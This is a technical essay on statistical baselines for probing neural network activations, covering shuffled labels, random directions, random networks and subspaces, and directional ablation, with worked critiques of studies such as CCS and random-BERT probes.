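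### Reasoning types that were also data sets

Bins with only one label can completely undermine a study, as happened in Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They asked whether Qwen3-14B, a language model with 5,120 dimensions per layer, represents deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning differently. (Abductive reasoning means finding the best explanation for some observations.) They used 250 questions of each kind, but took each kind from a different benchmark: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction.

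At layer 32, a linear probe identified the reasoning type of held-out questions with 100% accuracy. None of 5,000 shuffles matched this, so p was below 0.0002. But the reasoning-type label also identifies the benchmark, and the benchmarks differ in vocabulary, subject and layout. For example, αNLI questions have two answer options and the others have four. A free shuffle breaks the label's links to all of these features at once, so any one of them would have been enough for the probe to pass the test.

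To remove the influence of format, Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression to predict the activations from the benchmark's name, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the predictions and trained new probes on what remained. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for chance. They conclude that the separation is "entirely format-driven".

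The drop to chance doesn't support this conclusion, because it would have happened whatever the network represents. When the predictors include the benchmark's name, an ordinary regression fits the mean activation vector of each benchmark. With only this predictor, the remainder for question i is

rᵢ = hᵢ − (mean of h over all questions from the same benchmark).

These remainders have a mean of zero in every benchmark, even with the other predictors added. A linear probe separates classes by finding a direction in which their means differ, and the subtraction leaves no such direction, though the ridge penalty makes this slightly inexact. Suppose one activation is 10 for every deductive question, 20 for every inductive one and 30 for every abductive one, purely because of how the network reasons. After the subtraction, it is zero for all of them.

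Removing format can therefore remove real signal, and in this study it would have removed any that existed. If format and label have a correlation of r, regressing out format leaves 1 − r² of the variance in a direction that represents the label exactly. That is 75% at r = 0.5, 19% at r = 0.9, and zero in this study. If deduction takes more words than abduction, response length partly results from the reasoning, so regressing out length also removes some of the signal the probe is meant to detect.

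Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may remove real signal, and suggest leaving out the benchmark's name. The probe was still almost perfect when they used only LogiQA and ARC, which both have four options, so the number of options can't fully explain its accuracy. They also report that a classifier given only the number of options was 33.3% accurate. This is puzzling, because only αNLI has two options, so the classifier should reach 67% by identifying αNLI and guessing between the other two benchmarks.

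They also compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types. The closest description was the intended one for 42.5% of questions, which they treat as only marginally above chance. With 750 questions, however, that would be about five standard deviations above the chance rate of 33.3%, so the written reasoning seems to differ somewhat between benchmarks, for whatever reason.

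Shuffling labels within each benchmark can't answer the question either, because all questions in a benchmark have the same label, so the study needs different questions. Sahoo and colleagues propose benchmarks in which all three types of reasoning share the same layout and vocabulary, or probes for subtypes of reasoning within a single benchmark such as LogiQA. A researcher could then shuffle the labels among questions of the same format, and a probe that uses only the format would do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

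## Random directions and random networks as alternatives to shuffled labels

A label shuffle changes only the labels, not the network or its activations. A researcher can instead keep the labels and use random directions or a random network. Random directions show how well an arbitrary direction does on the same activations. Probes of random networks show how well the same method does on activations that training has not shaped. Either baseline's accuracy can be far above 50% on data where shuffled labels give 50%.

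### A truth probe fitted without labels

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) uses unlabelled data to look for a direction that represents truth. Collin Burns, Haotian Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and record the network's activations for both. They normalise the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.

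The probe gives each text a probability of being true, p = σ(w · h + c), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Exactly one of the two answers is correct, so the probabilities p₁ for "Yes" and p₀ for "No" should add up to one, and the smaller should be close to zero. Training therefore minimises the average of

L = (p₀ + p₁ − 1)² + min(p₀, p₁)².

Without the second term, a probe could reach a loss of zero by giving every text a probability of 0.5. With both terms, the best constant probability is 0.4, which has a loss of 0.2. The probe predicts "Yes" if p₁ is larger than p₀, so its prediction depends only on the direction w and the difference between the two activation vectors.

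Labels are needed only for scoring. A perfectly consistent probe has the same loss whether it is right or wrong about every question, so training can't determine which end of the direction means "true". The evaluation therefore reverses all predictions if accuracy is below 50%, which takes one bit of information from the test labels.

### Untrained probes with 75% accuracy

Fabien Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, compared CCS with untrained probes that had random weights. Roger used two language models, GPT-J and the question-answering model UnifiedQA, and only data sets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. On some of the easier data sets, the untrained probes averaged 75% accuracy.

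Choosing the sign after seeing the score explains very little of this. If a direction has nothing to do with truth, its accuracy on n test questions has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. Reversing the predictions whenever accuracy is below 50% turns every shortfall into a surplus. The average distance of a normal variable from its mean is 0.8 standard deviations, so the expected accuracy becomes

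0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5/√n = 0.5 + 0.4/√n.

For 1,000 questions, this is 51.3%. It would average 75% only if the test set had two or three questions. The difference between 51.3% and 75% must come from the activations, in which many directions are related to truth.

A simple model shows how strong that relation has to be. Suppose the difference between a question's two activation vectors is +μ plus noise if "Yes" is correct and −μ plus noise if "No" is correct. The noise is normal and spread evenly over many directions. Let f be the share of the total variance due to which answer is correct. If each random direction is given the sign that makes it more accurate, the average accuracy is 1/2 + arcsin(√f)/π.

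| Share of variance due to truth | Mean accuracy of random directions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 53% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 25% | 67% |
| 50% | 75% |

In this model, truth would have to account for half of the variance. That is plausible for texts that differ only in whether their last word is the right answer, especially in UnifiedQA, which its developers trained to answer such questions.

Shuffling the labels would not have revealed any of this. CCS doesn't use the labels, so a shuffle changes only the scoring, and with 1,000 questions 95% of shuffled scores would be below 53.1%. An untrained probe with an accuracy of 75% would easily pass the test. That result would be correct, because the direction is related to truth, but it wouldn't show whether CCS is a good way to find such a direction. Roger therefore recommends that future work on CCS use random probes as the baseline instead of 50% accuracy.

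One of the creators of CCS replied that going from 75% to 95% is still a large improvement, because it cuts errors fivefold, from 25% to 5%. They also doubted that random directions reach 75% with most models and data sets. Compared with guessing, which is wrong 50% of the time, an average random direction halves the errors and CCS cuts them tenfold.

A p-value, however, depends on how the accuracies of random directions are distributed, not just on their average. In the simple model with an average of 75%, these accuracies are spread evenly between 50% and 100%. One in ten random directions would match or beat CCS's 95%, so CCS would have a p-value of about 0.10 despite making a fifth as many errors as the average random direction. Real activations may give a narrower spread. Roger judges that both CCS and probes trained with labels do better than lucky random directions, but reports no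 p-values.

### Twenty directions at right angles

Roger also checked whether the direction CCS finds is unique. Using an idea from Nora Belrose, Roger ran CCS repeatedly and required each new direction to be at right angles to all earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds when the probes were trained on all data sets together. For UnifiedQA, it fell from 92% in the first round to 91% in the second.

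Random directions are a useful comparison here too. On a data set where single random directions average 75%, a set of 20 random directions at right angles to one another also averages 75%, since each is a random direction. Only the difference between 75% and roughly 90% is therefore surprising in Roger's result.

Another of Roger's experiments shows that the 20 probes relied on the same information, not on 20 separate representations of truth. Roger calculated the difference between the mean activations of true and false texts and removed this one direction from the activations. Both CCS and probes trained with labels then fell to about 50% accuracy. All the information that a linear probe can use was therefore in that direction, and each of the 20 probes worked because its own direction overlapped with it.

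Probes can be accurate even if their directions overlap only slightly with the mean difference. If 20 directions at right angles to one another overlap equally with the mean difference, the cosine of the angle between each direction and the mean difference is at most 1/√20, or 0.22, which is an angle of 77°. In the simple model, each of these probes could still be 92% accurate if the true and false texts were 6.3 standard deviations of noise away from their midpoint along the mean difference. Probes at right angles to one another can therefore give nearly the same answers. The CCS author's reply raised this possibility and suggested checking whether the 20 probes sort the texts in the same way.

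The direction CCS finds is nevertheless far from arbitrary, since runs with different random seeds led to similar directions. Roger notes that a cosine of 0.4 is large in so many dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.03 for UnifiedQA's 1,024 dimensions and 0.016 for GPT-J's 4,096.

The probe can also be accurate without meeting the conditions CCS trained it for. On test questions, its loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss it would get by giving every text a probability of 0.4. The probe often rated both answers as true or both as false, but it usually still gave the correct answer the higher probability.

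### Random subspaces

A multi-dimensional probe needs to be compared with random subspaces that have as many directions as the probe. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, used such subspaces to compare two probes of the same activations, one that predicts the correct option and one that predicts the option the language model will choose. With four options, each probe uses at most three directions.

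They used the mean principal angle to measure how far apart the two subspaces are. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions at right angles to those already chosen in the same subspace. The mean is 0° for identical subspaces and 90° for completely perpendicular ones. It averaged 88.7° across 100 pairs of random subspaces.

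The angle between the two probes' subspaces was 60° to 80° in the middle layers and rose to nearly 90° in the later ones. The baseline for random subspaces is 88.7°. Even the cosine of 80°, 0.17, is more than seven times the cosine of 88.7°, so the subspaces in the middle layers overlap far more than random ones do. In the later layers they hardly overlap more than chance.

A second measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), gave a different result. It compares how the examples are arranged after projection onto each subspace, and ranges from 0 for no similarity to 1 for the same arrangement. The two probes' subspaces had a CKA of 0.4 to 0.8 in all layers. A probe's subspace and a random one of the same size had a CKA of up to about 0.2, even though they are nearly perpendicular. Perpendicular subspaces can pick up the same variation because activations vary much more in some directions than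 in others. The 20 truth probes worked for a similar reason.

Park and colleagues used random subspaces only to study geometry, but they can also be used to test accuracy. A researcher would project the activations onto k random directions, train a probe on the resulting k numbers with the true labels, and record its held-out score. The scores from many random subspaces form a null distribution for a probe with k learned directions. If the learned probe scores higher than this distribution, the property is easier to read from its directions than from typical ones. If random subspaces do as well, the property may be spread over the whole space, as truth appears to be in Roger's easy data sets.

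### Dead salmon and random BERTs

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found apparent responses in its brain because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns of similar results in research on neural networks. In one of its examples, a probe predicted whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative with better than chance accuracy, even though it used activations from a BERT (a 2018 language model) whose weights were entirely random.

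The analogy is imperfect because the salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, whereas a random network's activations do contain information about the text. A random BERT gives each word its own random vector, so the average over a sentence depends on which words the sentence contains. A probe can learn from the labels that the vector for "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews. A permutation test would correctly detect that the labels and activations are related, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned about sentiment.

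To prevent this mistake, the paper proposes testing against random networks instead of shuffled labels. The researcher gives the network new random weights many times, trains the same kind of probe on each version with the true labels, and calculates the p-value as with shuffled labels. The paper's three experiments each use 100 random networks and tenfold cross-validation.

The first experiment probed for sentiment in 1,000 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged BERT's activations over each sentence. Probes of the trained BERT did much better than guessing at every layer. But they did not do significantly better than probes of random BERTs at any layer, although their advantage grew in the later layers.

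The second experiment probed for parts of speech in 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a collection of annotated news text, with one probe per layer for all tags. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, the only ones that did significantly better than the random networks. Effect sizes were much smaller against the random networks than against always guessing the most common tag.

The third experiment predicted latitude and longitude from Pythia-160M's activations for place names. The random versions of the network had new random weights in their transformer blocks (the layers that process the text) but kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens). A probe of the embeddings alone had an R² of about 0.45, around 100 standard deviations better than random guessing. Random blocks lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer. In the last layers, probes of the trained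 network scored about 25 standard deviations above probes of the random versions.

With 100 random networks, the lowest possible p-value after a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers is 0.12, so the significant results for the middle layers can't have come from a test corrected this way. Choosing a layer requires the same care here as with shuffled labels.

### What each comparison holds fixed

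These methods all produce a p-value from the same formula, but they support different conclusions.

| What the researcher randomises | What stays the same | What a low p-value supports |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Network, activations, probing method | The labels are related to the activations |
| Direction of the probe | Activations, labels | This direction predicts the labels better than a typical one |
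| All the network's weights | Architecture, texts, labels, probing method | The trained weights make the property easier to read than random weights do |
| Weights of the transformer blocks | The same, and also the trained embeddings | The trained blocks make the property easier to read than random blocks do |

A layer can contain the information and still fail the test with random networks, because the test measures what training added. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about parts of speech, which a probe can largely read from the word embeddings and which survive in a random network. A trained layer can even score below a random one, since training may discard details of the input that don't help with prediction, while random layers pass many of them on. For a clearer contrast, the paper suggests a task whose answer no linear probe could read from the tokens. One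 candidate would be the running parity of a string of bits, because no weighted sum of the bits gives it.

In the comparison for places, all 100 random networks have the same embeddings as the trained network, so every score at the embeddings is tied and p is 1. At the last layer, the random networks score only 0.38, less than the 0.45 at the embeddings. A trained network that passed its embeddings on unchanged would score 0.45 and could be far above the null distribution. If the standard deviation among random networks were 0.003, for example, 0.45 would be more than 20 standard deviations above 0.38. The paper concludes that Pythia learns to represent space beyond what its embeddings contain. To support this, the last layer would have to beat 0.45, and being 25 standard deviations above the random networks doesn't show that it does.

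This experiment also does not show where the embeddings' 0.45 comes from. Place names often contain pieces that are typical of a region, such as "San" or "ville", and a probe could learn where these occur even from random embeddings. Randomising the embeddings as well would separate this effect from that of geographical information the embeddings gained in training.

The paper also lists random rotations of the activations as an alternative null that takes little compute, but these can't test a linear probe. If a rotation R is applied to the activations h, applying it to the probe's weights w as well gives the same output, because (Rw) · (Rh) = w · h. The length of w doesn't change, so a ridge penalty has the same effect. Unless each dimension is scaled separately, every rotated copy gives exactly the original score and p is 1. Rotations make more sense for methods that examine individual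 activations.

### The same sentences every time

The random-network test uses the same sentences for every random network it draws, so its null distribution includes the variation between networks but not the variation from sampling sentences.

Suppose that a trained network and all random ones have a true accuracy of 70% on sentences in general. Across samples of 1,000 test sentences, each network's accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Suppose also that the random networks' errors have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, because these networks rely on the same words, but only 0.5 with the trained network's errors. The random networks' accuracies then typically differ from their average by only about half a point, while the trained network's accuracy typically differs from that average by 1.4 points. The trained network would therefore be significantly better at the 0.05 level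 in 29% of samples, even though its true accuracy is the same.

The test is technically correct, because if its null hypothesis were true and the trained network were just another random one, the p-value would be valid for any fixed set of sentences. But researchers already know that BERT's weights aren't random. They want to know whether training made the property easier to read, and to answer that they need to account for the sampling of sentences.

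One solution is to bootstrap the sentences. For each sentence, the researcher subtracts the average accuracy of the random networks' probes from the trained probe's accuracy. The researcher then draws many samples of sentences with replacement and averages the differences in each sample. The spread of these averages gives a confidence interval for the gain from training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends bootstrapping the inputs, which takes little compute because the researcher can reuse the saved activations. The interval would still cover only one trained network, so a claim about training in general would also require several networks trained from different random starting points.

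### Properties that a task doesn't need

Even if a probe beats shuffled labels, random directions and random networks, the network may not use the property the probe predicts. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training networks on data where a property could not help with the task.

The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From the 392,702 training pairs in the MultiNLI data set, the researchers selected the 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences are in the past tense. Because tense never varies in these pairs, it can't help to tell the three answers apart. They trained one network on these pairs and another on an equally large random sample of all pairs, then probed both for tense, using separate sentences in the present and past. They repeated the procedure for whether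 the subject is singular and for whether the object is singular. No word that determines a label appeared in both the probe's training and test sets, which rules out memorisation.

The results below are for a recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its activations. Chance is 50%.

| Word vectors before training | Property | Ordinary sample | Property held constant |
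|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Pretrained | Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Pretrained | Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% |
| Random | Tense | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Random | Subject number | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Random | Object number | 63.9% | 63.8% |

The probes performed almost the same whether or not a property could help with the task. Pretrained word vectors made a large difference, which means that much of what the probes detected came from an earlier training task. A comparison with untrained networks would show how much of the remaining 63% to 69% comes from the architecture and the words alone.

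Ravichander and colleagues identified tense with a parser and simple rules, which agreed with the original probing labels only 89% of the time, so some pairs in the supposedly constant set must have had different tenses. They avoided this problem in an artificial task with strings of the letters a and b, where the answer depends only on whether two strings start with the same letter. They inserted the letter c after the first letter of a random half of the strings. The task didn't require c, but a probe still predicted its presence with accuracy well above chance. Networks with fewer dimensions preserved less of this useless information, but larger probes did not necessarily find more of it.

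Park and colleagues found a gap in the opposite direction, where a model's answers use a property less than one might expect. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-7B chose the correct option for 58.8% of questions, while a probe of its activations identified it for 80.1%. They interpret this as information in the model that it doesn't use in its answers. On tests of factual knowledge, the probe was hardly more accurate than the model.

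A probe trained on a benchmark's labels can also learn the benchmark's conventions. In BBQ, a test of social bias, the correct option is "undetermined" for about half of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B chose it for only 13% to 27% of them, while the probes chose it for 38% to 51%. Unlike the model, the probes had thousands of labelled examples from which they could learn that "undetermined" is often right.

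Park and colleagues also changed the model's activations so that the directions predicting its choice agreed with the first probe's answer. On the questions about age, this raised Llama's accuracy from 59.9% to 76.8%. The intervention clearly influences the model's choices, but it also gives the model whatever the probe learned from the labels, so the improvement doesn't show that the model already encoded the answers.

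### Deleting what the probe reads

The usual test of whether a network uses a property is ablation: the researcher deletes the probe's direction from the activations and measures how much worse the network becomes at its task. If ŵ is the direction scaled to length one, the new activations are

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ.

Jiang trained small networks to track parity, open brackets or the arrangement of three objects, and found that deleting a probe's direction from the activations doesn't remove the property. In 58 of 60 runs, a new probe trained on the ablated activations had an accuracy within 0.02 of the original's. For brackets in a transformer's first layer, both probes had an accuracy of 1.000. Deleting all the directions of a probe with several outputs didn't remove the property either.

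Two copies of the same information can explain this. If the activations are (y, y) and the probe reads the first number, deleting it leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second. The network may depend on either copy, so the accuracy it loses when one direction is deleted, whether large or small, doesn't show whether it needs the property. In the bracket task, deleting the probe's direction reduced a network's accuracy by almost a third, although the number of open brackets was still perfectly readable.

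The layer where a probe is most accurate is also not necessarily the one most sensitive to deleting the probe's direction. In a Pythia-160M that Jiang fine-tuned on the bracket task, probe accuracy peaked at layer 11, but deletion did the most damage at layer 7.

Jiang used iterative nullspace projection to remove the property more thoroughly. After deleting the probe's direction, the researcher trains a new probe, deletes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe beats chance. Jiang deleted at most 100 directions, in networks with 128 dimensions. Deleting so many directions could harm a network whatever they represent, so Jiang compared the damage with the damage from deleting random subspaces of the same size. The table shows averages over four training runs, with the loss as a share of the network's original margin above chance. Mamba and Mamba-2 are alternatives to the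 transformer.

| Task | Network | Layer | Directions deleted | Loss, probes' directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Mamba-2 | 3 | 66 | 97% | 0% |
| Parity | Mamba | 3 | 72 | 46% | 0% |
| Arrangement | Transformer | 3 | 96 | 97% | 4% |
| Brackets | Transformer | 0 | 32 | 83% | 4% |
| Brackets | Transformer | 0 | 100 | 93% | 59% |

The last two rows show why the comparison with random subspaces matters. Deleting 100 directions found by the probes reduces the transformer's margin by 93%, but deleting 100 random directions reduces it by 59%. With 32 directions, nearly all of the loss is specific to the ones the probes found.

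A random subspace of the same size as the probes' subspace may not contain the same amount of variance. Deleting 96 random directions from a 128-dimensional layer removes three-quarters of the variance on average, and a signal along any one direction typically keeps about half its original strength. The probes' directions may contain most of the layer's variance. Jiang matched the variance when comparing single directions, and found that deleting random ones did almost no harm. For whole subspaces, Jiang matched only the number of directions.

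The parity result at layer 3 is less informative than the bracket result at layer 0. Layer 3 is the last of the four layers, and the network's output layer is itself a kind of linear probe for the same labels. If no linear probe can decode parity from layer 3, the output layer should fail too, so a loss close to 100% is almost guaranteed. After layer 0, three more layers could in principle have recovered the bracket count from what was left.

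One of the four Mamba runs on parity is an exception. Deleting 23 directions at layer 3 lowered a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, practically chance, but the network still solved the task. Since no later layer could have computed the parity again, the parity must still have been present in the activations in a form the linear probe missed.
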